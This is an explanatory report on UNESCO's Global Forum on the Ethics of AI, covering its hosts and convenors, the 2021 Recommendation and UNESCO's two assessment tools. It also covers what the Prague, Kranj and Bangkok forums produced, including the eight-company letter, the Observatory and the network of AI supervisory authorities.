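# UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI: its hosts, convenors and outcomes

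## What is the forum, and who convenes it?

The Global Forum on the Ethics of AI is a recurring international meeting about how governments carry out one document, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted that document in November 2021. Ministers and officials attend the forum alongside researchers, companies and civil society groups. UNESCO convenes it, and a different government has hosted it each time:

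- Prague, Czech Republic: 13 December 2022
- Kranj, Slovenia: 5–6 February 2024
- Bangkok, Thailand: 24–27 June 2025
- Riyadh, Saudi Arabia: 14–17 September 2026

According to the announcement in DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Riyadh forum aims to advance the Recommendation in all member states and exchange experience between regions. Much of that experience comes from two assessment tools that UNESCO built to accompany the Recommendation.

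### The Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 paragraphs and covers eleven policy areas, from data and education to gender and health. Many paragraphs open with "Member States should". Some provisions are so broad that almost any government could claim to meet them, such as the one that AI governance should be inclusive, transparent and multidisciplinary. Others are specific enough to check. Under the Recommendation, governments should set out a procedure for public authorities to assess the ethical effects of AI systems, with external review. Authorities should examine both existing and planned systems, ask first whether AI is appropriate at all, and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. People should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, and to ask for a human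 instead. States should not give AI systems legal personality, so that responsibility always rests with a person or a company.

The Recommendation is not binding. The General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of all its members, recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". States also do their own monitoring, according to their "specific conditions", and UNESCO's role is to supply methods, collect data and spread good practice. UNESCO has sometimes written that its members "signed" the Recommendation, but it is not a treaty and no government ratified it. Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, told reporters in 2021 that the organisation would ask states to report regularly on their progress, according to the Saudi Gazette. Any pressure on states comes from having to show progress to their peers. A forum every year or two gives ministers an occasion to do so in public, and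 a mild incentive to have progress to report.

All 193 UNESCO members, including China and the United Kingdom, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, as Computer Weekly reported in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), on that year's drafting talks, lists it and the Holy See as the two non-member states among the observers. It rejoined under President Biden, about two years before July 2025 according to Michigan Public (2025), which brought the membership to 194. The figure of 194 sometimes given for the adoption is therefore wrong, because it includes the United States, which rejoined after the vote. In *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*, the Saudi Press Agency also promised participation from 194 countries before the event began, but that figure is the size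 of the whole membership and a poor guide to which countries attended.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO acknowledged that its members differ greatly in their readiness to implement it, and promised a tool to assess each one. The resulting *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, is a long questionnaire about a country. UNESCO launched it at the Prague forum, together with the Ethical Impact Assessment.

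The RAM opens with general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. It then covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. Many of the items are statistics that UNESCO can fill in beforehand from public databases, such as the share of people with electricity or the average broadband speed. The legal questions are more probing. If a country has a national AI strategy, the team must also answer whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan, a body in charge and provisions for monitoring. These follow-up questions are probably more informative than the first one, because a strategy is easy to publish.

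UNESCO sketches the work in a country as seven steps:

1. UNESCO identifies the country with its field offices, or the government asks to take part.
2. UNESCO secures political support at a high level and, in parallel, launches a national team. Ideally this includes ministry officials, academics, civil society, a company representative, a UNESCO specialist and someone from the country's National Commission for UNESCO.
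3. A local consultant or partner organisation coordinates the team and consolidates its answers, with support from headquarters.
4. At a launch event, senior politicians show their backing, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees an action plan with milestones.
5. A mid-term workshop deals with the gaps. The team may have to go back to the senior officials for data that it could not get.
6. At a closing workshop the team presents a draft report to a wider group, and UNESCO introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment.
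7. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen.

A country can repeat the assessment later. The outline is only an example, and how closely anyone follows it depends on the money available. UNESCO launched the process in Indonesia in May 2024, as Rumah Pemilu reported in *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*. A more recent product is the *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), available from the UN's development agency, UNDP.

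An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment, which makes the results more trustworthy, but officials of the government being assessed sit on the team, and UNESCO accepts that some questions will go unanswered. UNESCO also says it does not intend to rank countries, though it promises "comparative information" so that they can learn from each other. Comparing countries without ranking them is more acceptable to governments and suits a forum where ministers present their own reports, but it also makes it easy for a weak performer to go unnoticed.

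### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) examines a single AI system, whereas the RAM examines a country. It is intended mainly for officials who buy AI systems for governments, though a company can apply it to its own product. If a ministry wanted software to sort benefit claims, for example, the assessment would go roughly as follows.

The project team first states the system's aim, who uses it, whether those users can opt out or challenge an output, and which outside models it depends on. The team then screens for proportionality, asking whether anyone considered doing the job with a simpler algorithm or none at all. The screening also covers whether someone could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out, and whether the system's effects are hard to reverse. The team also records who has final authority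 over the project and plans how to consult the people the system will affect.

The second part covers UNESCO's principles under seven headings: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. Under each, the team lists its safeguards and then the good and bad effects it expects. For each possible harm, it estimates the severity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), who would suffer and for how long, how far the harm could be remedied, and how likely it is. It then records what further mitigation is needed and which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately. One of UNESCO's sample entries is a system that cannot detect data poisoning, which is tampering with its training data.

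The team should start all this at the design stage, use it again when choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running.

The weak point is that procurement officers often don't know how a vendor trained its model. UNESCO suggests putting such questions to the bidders and, where relevant, counting the answers in the selection. That may well be the only practical approach, but it relies on companies to describe their own products while they compete for a contract. Outsiders could check the answers if governments published the completed assessments, which UNESCO encourages but leaves to governments to decide.

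### Who does what: host and convenor

The Czech presidency of the Council of the European Union hosted the first forum under UNESCO's patronage, according to *First Global Forum on Ethics of AI*, a notice from Malta's digital innovation authority (MDIA). *UNESCO to Host Global AI Ethics Forum in Bangkok*, a blog post from The Day After AI, lists UNESCO and three Thai ministries as joint hosts of the Bangkok forum. The announcement on DevelopmentAid lists UNESCO and Saudi Arabia as co-hosts of the Riyadh forum, with the kingdom represented by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE).

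The labels are used too loosely to show a move from patron to partner. Four accounts of the same four-day event in Riyadh describe the roles differently. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum* names SDAIA and UNESCO as co-hosts. Ajel News' *Riyadh to host UNESCO-backed Global Forum on AI Ethics in September* returns to "patronage" and adds that the Saudi national commission for UNESCO coordinated the event. Okaz (2026) describes UNESCO as the organiser and SDAIA as a participant in the organising, while the Saudi Press Agency describes SDAIA as the organiser and UNESCO as its partner.

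Firmer facts about the division of work are few:

- **Money.** The European Union has co-funded the forum since 2024, the year of the Kranj edition, according to DevelopmentAid. The announcement gives no amounts, and how UNESCO and the host split the rest is unclear.
- **Invitations.** Slovenia's digital minister, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, invited Ambassador Simona-Mirela Miculescu to Kranj, as UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. So the host sent at least some of the invitations there.
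- **Programme.** For Bangkok, a call for papers brought in research from around the world, and IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* reports 36 papers selected for presentation and 12 named as the best. IRCAI is an AI research centre in Ljubljana, so part of the programme ran through a body that belonged to neither the Thai government nor UNESCO's own staff.

IRCAI and ICAIRE are both UNESCO Category 2 centres. Such centres work under UNESCO's auspices and may use its name, but their host states fund them and they are not legally part of UNESCO. When one helps to run a forum, its role is somewhere between convenor and host.

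It is also unclear how a country gets to host. The Riyadh announcement lists the earlier hosts but doesn't mention a bidding process, criteria or a vote. Two of the four hosts, Slovenia and Saudi Arabia, each have a Category 2 centre for AI, which is weak evidence that an existing tie to UNESCO helps.

UNESCO settled the draft of the Recommendation in 2021 at an intergovernmental meeting of experts nominated by member states. The Bangkok forum was instead classified as an "International Congress", according to GCED Clearinghouse's event listing, *The 3rd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers can still issue a declaration at a congress, but a text from one does not necessarily have the agreement of UNESCO's whole membership.

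### The officials

Audrey Azoulay of France was UNESCO's Director-General from 2017 to November 2025, a period that included the first three forums. Her successor is Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities. The Executive Board chose him in October 2025 by 55 votes to 2, according to Al-Monitor's *UN cultural agency selects Egypt's El-Enany new chief* (2025), and the General Conference confirmed him with 172 of 174 ballots, according to Smedley (2025). ITU's *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany* gives 15 November 2025 as the start of his four-year term. The Riyadh forum was the first of his tenure.

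His deputy, Åsa Regnér, is a former Swedish minister who later worked at UN Women and ran Save the Children Sweden. She was appointed Deputy Director-General on 2 March 2026, according to the OECD's *Åsa Regnér*.

The Social and Human Sciences Sector is responsible for UNESCO's AI ethics work, including the forum. It issued both tools and supplies specialists to the national RAM teams. Gabriela Ramos headed the sector as Assistant Director-General when the tools came out in 2023, and wrote the foreword to each. By April 2026, five months before the Riyadh forum, she had left and nobody had permanently replaced her. An organisation chart from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), marks the post as vacant and puts Lidia Arthur Brito's name beside it in brackets, which presumably means that she was covering it. Brito, from Mozambique, already had a full-time job as Assistant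 Director-General for Africa and external relations, and the chart also lists her in brackets for the natural sciences. Lower in the sector, Irakli Khodeli led its Jakarta unit when Indonesia began its assessment in 2024.

### The United States' withdrawal

On 22 July 2025 the United States told UNESCO that it would leave. In the State Department's statement, *The United States Withdraws*, Bruce (2025) objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals and to its admission of Palestine as a member. Under the UNESCO constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the country remains a full member until then (South Asian Herald, *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of 2026*).

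The US withdrawal has almost no legal effect on the Recommendation, which is voluntary for everyone and on which the United States had no vote. The loss of funding is more serious. The United States supplies about 8% of UNESCO's budget, according to Al-Monitor, and Gulf News' *Egyptian takes reins at Unesco rocked by Trump pullout* reports that European governments are reluctant to make up the difference. It is hard to say how much of the loss will reach the forum, because the EU and the hosts also contribute.

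The withdrawal's effect on influence is harder to estimate. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American, and from January their home government will have no seat in the organisation whose standard the forum promotes. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) places the loss mainly on the American side, because the country would give up a say in global discussions that China, among others, would gladly take over. The forum has met without American membership before, in Prague, while the United States was still outside UNESCO. American delegates could also attend after the withdrawal, as they did when they observed the 2021 drafting talks as non-members, but it is unclear whether this administration would send anyone to a fifth forum.

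## What came of the first two forums, in Prague and Kranj?

The Prague forum was a one-day meeting that mainly presented UNESCO's two assessment tools. The Kranj forum, almost fourteen months later, was far larger. Its two main outcomes were a letter in which eight companies promised to build AI ethically and the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a UNESCO website. Governments do not appear to have adopted a declaration at either forum.

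### Prague, 13 December 2022

The Czech government held the first forum in the Czernin Palace, the home of its foreign ministry, on the theme "Ensuring inclusion in the AI world". Foreign minister Jan Lipavský opened it. In the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum*, he welcomes the Recommendation as an instrument that "seeks to regulate the use of AI", though it is voluntary. Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister for digitalisation, was to chair the ministers' discussion, according to the programme that ActuIA (2022) published beforehand. Marek Havrda, the deputy minister for European affairs, moderated an expert roundtable.

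Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of France's computing research institute, lists thirteen governments at the meeting: Argentina, Austria, Belgium, Chile, the Czech Republic, Ecuador, Indonesia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Eight are European and none is African, although the forum was about inclusion and digital ministers from Africa and the Caribbean were on the programme. GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a blog post from a company whose chief executive took part, does mention speakers from both regions. Inria's list may be incomplete, or those speakers may not have represented governments.

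The agenda also had a European focus. One session covered how the Recommendation fitted with the AI law the EU was then drafting, and whether UNESCO and the EU could work together on national reforms. Another discussed possible EU support for carrying out the Recommendation, particularly in Africa. Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, spoke of a "real convergence" between the two organisations. This may help explain why the EU co-funded the next forum.

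The two main roundtables were about UNESCO's tools, but experts also discussed gender bias, environmental protection and the role of companies. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's institute for data science and AI, was scheduled to moderate the roundtable on the RAM, which covered inclusion, transparency and discrimination. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) sent a speaker to present its research on bias in algorithms.

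Havrda's roundtable was on the Ethical Impact Assessment. Nayat Sánchez-Pi, the head of Inria Chile, argued there that developers should assess ethics throughout a system's development, not separately at the end. She wanted checks built into widely used open-source tools such as scikit-learn, a machine learning library, so that less technical users would get them automatically. She also asked for more formal verification, meaning software that can prove a system has certain safety properties. She admitted that this was not a trivial problem. It is also a more ambitious idea than the assessment UNESCO published the next year, which is still a questionnaire that people fill in by hand.

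No declaration, chair's summary or other concluding text from Prague has turned up. The Czech ministry, which would have had good reason to advertise one, mentions none, and neither do Inria Chile or GoodAI. Havrda said that ministers and experts from several continents had shared "concrete practices" that day. The forum therefore produced no commitments to which a government could be held. Its lasting product was the pair of tools, which UNESCO would presumably have released anyway.

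### Kranj, 5–6 February 2024

Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, under Emilija Stojmenova Duh, organised the second forum at the Brdo Congress Centre near Kranj. The theme was "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". More than 600 people from almost 70 countries attended, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

The minister said Slovenia was chosen for its long tradition of work on AI. The most visible part of that tradition, at least for UNESCO, is IRCAI, the research centre in Ljubljana. UNESCO (2019) put Slovenia's proposal for the centre to its General Conference in November 2019, and GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* (2020) records the founding agreement, signed a few months later. IRCAI was the first AI centre under UNESCO's auspices. Jernej Pikalo, the education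 minister who signed for Slovenia, says in GOV.SI's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* (2020) that he expected it to be a model for similar centres elsewhere.

IRCAI started within the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Ljubljana. Mitja Jermol, who ran a department there, expected the centre to operate independently after about two years, according to The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action*. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* names John Shawe-Taylor as its head. He was also on the impact assessment roundtable in Prague, so the centre had a part in the forum before Slovenia hosted it. At its sixth anniversary, IRCAI described its work as covering training, research, international policy, entrepreneurship,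 digital infrastructure and outreach. The centre gave the Slovenian government a working relationship with UNESCO on the forum's subject, which few other countries had. This doesn't prove that IRCAI won Slovenia the forum, and the ministry did not say so.

Attendance was much broader than in Prague. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, came in person and co-chaired the forum, according to GOV.SI's *Prime Minister Robert Golob meets with UNESCO Director-General Audrey Azoulay* (2024). So did Marija Pejčinović Burić, the head of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. Stojmenova Duh also held meetings with:

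- Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy
- Joshua Black of the US National Security Council
- Abdullah Alghamdi, president of SDAIA, the Saudi agency that would help to run the Riyadh forum two years later
- ministers from Chile, Gabon and the Netherlands, and Spain's secretary of state for AI

The list is in *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge*, by Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

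Representatives of fifteen countries, from Senegal and Vietnam to Estonia and the United States, spent the first morning describing how ready their countries were for AI. GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* records mostly anecdotes from the session. Jamaica had three people under 30 on its AI working group, Romania's prime minister had an AI adviser whom companies could also consult, and an American envoy recommended being as agile as basketball players. The next day, Huub Jansen of the Dutch digital infrastructure authority said "We don't know exactly where we are going" about his country's working group on AI.

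GOV.SI also wrote that about 50 countries were taking part in the RAM and that another 150 would join "in the near future", which would bring the total above UNESCO's membership. Nine months later, just over 55 countries were taking part, according to Werner (2024) in *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide*.

### The letter from eight companies

The letter is two pages long. Its title presents it as a commitment by private companies to work with UNESCO on ethical and responsible AI. The signatories were:

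- GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators
- INNIT, apparently a food technology company
- Lenovo Group
- LG AI Research, part of South Korea's LG Group
- Mastercard
- Microsoft
- Salesforce, which sells business software
- Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign. Several of the signatories were better known for buying AI or selling it inside other products than for building the most capable models. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) dates the signing to Monday 5 February, while STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) dates it to the Tuesday.

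Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies* gives the fullest account of the text. The companies accept that everyone who designs, develops, buys, sells or uses AI, including businesses, has a duty to respect human rights. They also agree that companies must carry out due diligence to identify AI's harmful effects and take timely measures to prevent, mitigate or remedy them "in line with domestic legislation". They call this an ethical minimum.

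The passage on testing is the most thoughtful. The signatories agree that tests before release are essential but not enough, because developers keep updating and fine-tuning systems already in use. They are therefore "conscious of the need" to assess and reduce risks after deployment as well, but this wording does not commit them to doing so. The companies do not say which tests they will run, how often, or what result would stop a release. Their promise to act in line with domestic law adds little in countries where the law has few requirements. Media Rights Agenda identifies only one specific commitment, which is to collaborate with UNESCO.

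Nobody seems to check whether the companies keep to the agreement. Media Rights Agenda describes no reporting duty, deadline or monitoring body. UNESCO wrote in its press release, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part in guaranteeing human rights, but Le Priol (2024), reporting for La Croix, is right that it is not binding. UNESCO also called it the first time that companies had engaged with the UN in this area. This is hard to reconcile with the same press release's description of an existing UNESCO Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica.

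At the forum, Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned Le Priol that voluntary schemes like the letter can collapse once they conflict with financial interests. He cited the social network X, which had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation the year before, but allowed that UNESCO's scheme might hold up better. Vilas Dhar, of the philanthropic Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, told Le Priol that it was up to civil society to hold the signatories to account, and that ordinary people could help through what they buy and by lobbying their governments. This is a reasonable hope, but the letter contains very little that campaigners could measure a company against.

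A voluntary pledge can be easier to check than the Kranj letter. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers of the most advanced models agreed to publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds and the steps they would take if a model crossed one. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), an annotated register of AI policy documents. No third party verified them either, but anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, while the Kranj letter has no such test.

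No ninth signature has been found. Azoulay called on other technology companies to follow the first eight, but the later announcements are about joining the Business Council, which is different from signing the letter. UNESCO announced that Salesforce would join the council under an agreement made at the forum, and would conduct impact assessments and promote the Recommendation among companies. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, described itself as the sixth member worldwide. In March 2026 the software company Quanam (2026) still named six: Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, Lenovo, Telstra and the Mexican baker Grupo Bimbo. It added "among others", so there may be more members.

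The council has also begun to open national branches. Uruguay's is the first in Latin America, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council*. For 2026, the Uruguayan branch planned to work ethics into business practice and build technical skills, and Quanam expected it to send representatives to Riyadh.

Part of the council's job is to help design and carry out the Ethical Impact Assessment. Governments are meant to use it to vet AI suppliers, which is awkward because some council members are AI suppliers. Suppliers know things about their systems that procurement officers don't, so there is a case for consulting them, but it would be better if someone without products to sell had the final say over the assessment's questions.

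It is unclear whether any of the eight signatories has reported on its commitments, since a company could cover them in a general report on responsible AI without mentioning Kranj. In March 2026, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a study of 3,000 companies. About 44% reported having an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*. The eight signatories are ahead of most companies by that standard, but the figures cover what companies say about themselves and don't show whether the eight kept their commitments.

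### The Observatory

UNESCO built the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory with the Alan Turing Institute and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Dhar's foundation supported it. Ramos and Leslie presented it at Kranj with Reinhard Scholl of the ITU. MDIA quotes Ramos as arguing that governments had moved on from whether to regulate AI to "the urgent question of how", and that the Observatory would begin to provide answers.

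It publishes three main kinds of material:

- results of the RAM, with a profile of each country
- research, case studies and policy advice from outside experts, under the name AI Ethics and Governance Lab
- worldwide statistics on reported AI incidents, national strategies, private investment and patents

The RAM results are the most valuable, because other organisations also compile similar statistics. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share their RAM results, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. That was a small start when about 50 countries were taking part, but each report requires months of work with a government.

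UNESCO launched a companion project, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, at Kranj. It is a pool of academics, consultants and officials who advise governments on request, mainly by helping them use the two tools. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists it as ongoing, with no end date.

Some planned additions to the Observatory have been slow to arrive. UNESCO and Achim Rosemann, a researcher then associated with Cambridge, set out to build a free directory of civil society groups working on AI ethics, funded by a British research grant made in 2022. Groups would have to be independent of both state and market. The directory could help the campaigners Dhar was counting on. In November 2024, Werner said that the directory and a platform for UNESCO's expert networks to work together were still under construction.

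The Observatory still seems to be active. The Hariri Foundation, in desk research up to 10 September 2026, describes it as the host of a network of national AI supervisory authorities. The Foundation also lists published RAM reports on Ghana, Ukraine, Colombia, the Philippines, Nigeria and Thailand, and considers the RAM the best available baseline for comparing how well developing countries can govern AI. UNESCO and the Indian government released a report on India in 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. It is unclear how often UNESCO revises the older country profiles. The field changes so quickly that a profile from early 2024 would now be mostly of historical interest.

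### Too much regulation, too little money?

The clearest dissent at Kranj came from Fadi Daou of Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva. He was presenting the results of Globethics' discussion with the Club of Rome, a think tank, in November 2023. *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (Globethics, 2024) records his objection that AI governance concentrates on regulation and risk management, when it should primarily be about setting a strategy and finding the resources for inclusive innovation. He invited others to help secure investment funds for projects that use AI to narrow the gaps within and between societies. He also thought that education, a field Globethics works in, got too little attention. He still praised both Stojmenova Duh and Ramos.

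The organisers saw rules as a large part of the answer. Ramos told the companies at Kranj that a common framework for governing AI would benefit innovation and business as well as people. UNESCO later named stronger national regulatory frameworks and institutions as one of the forum's primary outcomes. That summary is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appeared almost nine months after the event and closely follows the advance programme for Prague, including the phrase "emerging EU legal framework" and nearly the same list of parallel sessions. Still, regulation was clearly a concern at the time. EU member states had approved the text of the AI Act three days before the forum opened. In her speech, *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pejčinović Burić promoted a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI that was then almost finished.

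Daou's objection is a little unfair to the discussions. *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle* (2024), by Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, records that UNESCO's moderator opened the first panel on the second day with a question about the unequal distribution of resources. Renata Mielli of Brazil's science ministry called for investment in data centres so that countries keep control of their health, education and security data. Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, wanted states to fund universities, which cannot compete with private companies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that hardly anyone applies AI to poverty, hunger or clean water because there is little profit in it.

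His objection fits the outcomes much better. A letter of principles, a website and a pool of advisers help governments write better rules, and advice is useful to a ministry with few specialists. But none of them funds a data centre or a university department, and no government or company seems to have pledged money for such things at Kranj.

International debate has since moved toward Daou's view. In the Hariri Foundation's view, political meetings on AI now focus mainly on access to computing power, data and skills, and less on risk. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund of $1–3 billion to help countries build up their AI capacity, but as of September 2026 the foundation had found no evidence that anyone had paid into it.

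## What did the Bangkok forum set up?

The Bangkok forum set up two international networks, one for public authorities that supervise AI and one for civil society groups and universities. Thailand also announced a regional centre for AI governance, which was still being developed a year later. As in Prague and Kranj, ministers do not appear to have adopted a declaration.

The forum ran from 24 to 27 June 2025 on the theme "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion". It was the first edition in the Asia-Pacific region.

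### What Thailand wanted

Three Thai ministries hosted the forum with UNESCO: Digital Economy and Society; Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation; and Education. The digital ministry seems to have taken the lead, through its Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA). In Tourism Thailand's *The 3rd UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* (2025), the invitation comes from UNESCO and Prasert Chandraruangthong, then deputy prime minister and digital minister.

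On the first day, Prasert and Lidia Arthur Brito, a UNESCO Assistant Director-General, co-chaired a session for ministers and senior officials from over 20 countries. Prasert proposed an AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC) in Thailand at the session. The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025) describes the centre's intended work as exchanging policies, training people and promoting research on ethical AI. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra opened the main forum the next day and announced the centre's launch. She and UNESCO's Audrey Azoulay agreed that the centre would become a UNESCO regional partner for carrying out the Recommendation, according to ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025).

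That title is a fair summary of what Thailand wanted. According to The Reporter Asia, Thailand also hoped a reputation for trustworthy AI would attract foreign investment and technology companies. Paetongtarn also used her speech to promote the national AI plan. The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025) lists $15.4 billion for infrastructure and targets of 90,000 AI professionals, 50,000 developers and 10 million users.

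These were domestic targets, and Thailand had no obligation to UNESCO to meet them. The closing press release, ACN Newswire's *GFEAI 2025 Concludes Successfully* (2025), presents the $15.4 billion investment as a way to generate at least 4 billion baht of economic value by 2027. Four billion baht is only about $120 million, less than 1% of the investment, so the two figures presumably belong to different programmes.

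Paetongtarn was already in political trouble over a leaked phone call with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister. Thailand's Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July, four days after the forum closed, and removed her from office on 29 August. Prasert had told The Nation that the AI plan would continue through an expected cabinet reshuffle.

The plan for the centre survived, but it moved slowly. By June 2026 Thailand had a new digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, but Chaichana Mitrpant still ran ETDA. Chaichana then announced that ETDA's AI Governance Centre, which dates from 2022, would become the AIGPC, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. The centre Paetongtarn launched in 2025 was therefore largely an existing unit with a new role, and ETDA was still reorganising it a year later.

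ETDA hopes that the AIGPC will become a UNESCO Category 2 centre, like IRCAI in Slovenia. Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026) reports that the feasibility studies, committee reviews and UNESCO's evaluation are expected to last until early 2028. Much of the work doesn't depend on that status. After a student used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's picture, ETDA adapted UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment into a playbook for schools and trained 100 secondary teachers in AI ethics. It also proposed making its voluntary AI guidelines mandatory for all state agencies.

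Paetongtarn also said Thailand was developing a tool to track how UNESCO's members carry out the Recommendation. States otherwise monitor themselves, so an outside tracker could have put pressure on them. Neither GovInsider nor Thailand4 mentions the tool among ETDA's work in 2026, so it may have been dropped when her government ended.

### Who came, and who stayed away

The attendance figures conflict:

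- **About 1,200 people from 88 countries.** This is the figure in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* and from ASPBAE, an adult education association for Asia and the South Pacific. Irakli Khodeli, the head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, also spoke of 88 countries.
- **104 countries.** ETDA gives this figure, without a headcount. ACN Newswire has over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries.
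- **More than 2,700 people from 90 countries.** This comes from IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026), seven months after the event.

Nobody seems to have explained the differences. The last headcount is more than double the first, but the number of countries is almost the same, so the extra people probably came from countries already counted. They could be online viewers, or local visitors to Bangkok AI Week, a public programme of exhibitions and workshops that Thailand ran alongside the forum. ETDA's 104 might be a count of registrations. The safest figure for the forum itself is 1,200 people from 88 countries, because several early accounts agree on it, though they may all have taken it from UNESCO.

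The United States and China sent no government delegations to the Bangkok forum, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek were also absent, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). The article is a South China Morning Post report from a trip that UNESCO paid for, which makes its unflattering details more believable. Most of the 35 ministers came from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America. An official from the US National Security Council had attended the Kranj forum, so American participation declined in Bangkok, a month before the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO.

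Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP did attend, according to The Thaiger's *UNESCO*. So did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had also spoken at Kranj. He told a panel that countries can easily agree on words like transparency but find it much harder to turn them into practical measures. UNESCO intends the two networks to help with this.

### The network of AI supervisors

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS) exists to help regulators that enforce AI laws learn from one another. Governments may assign enforcement to data protection or cybersecurity regulators that are new to AI.

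The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) had a large part in the network's origins. According to Computable, the RDI chairs a European working group of AI supervisors, which has studied the subject since 2020 with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The RDI also runs an EU-funded project with UNESCO to help authorities build the skills to supervise AI under the EU's AI Act. In May 2025, a month before the Bangkok forum, that project brought supervisors and researchers to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The resulting collection of papers, UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), credits the European working group with showing that shared experience helps authorities get ready faster, and presents GNAIS as an application of the same idea. ASPBAE also names the RDI among the regulators with which UNESCO developed the network.

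Azoulay announced GNAIS in her opening speech on 25 June, and UNESCO launched it the next day. It already had members on 24 June, when Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sent an official to a closed session where current members discussed their priorities (CNPD, 2025).

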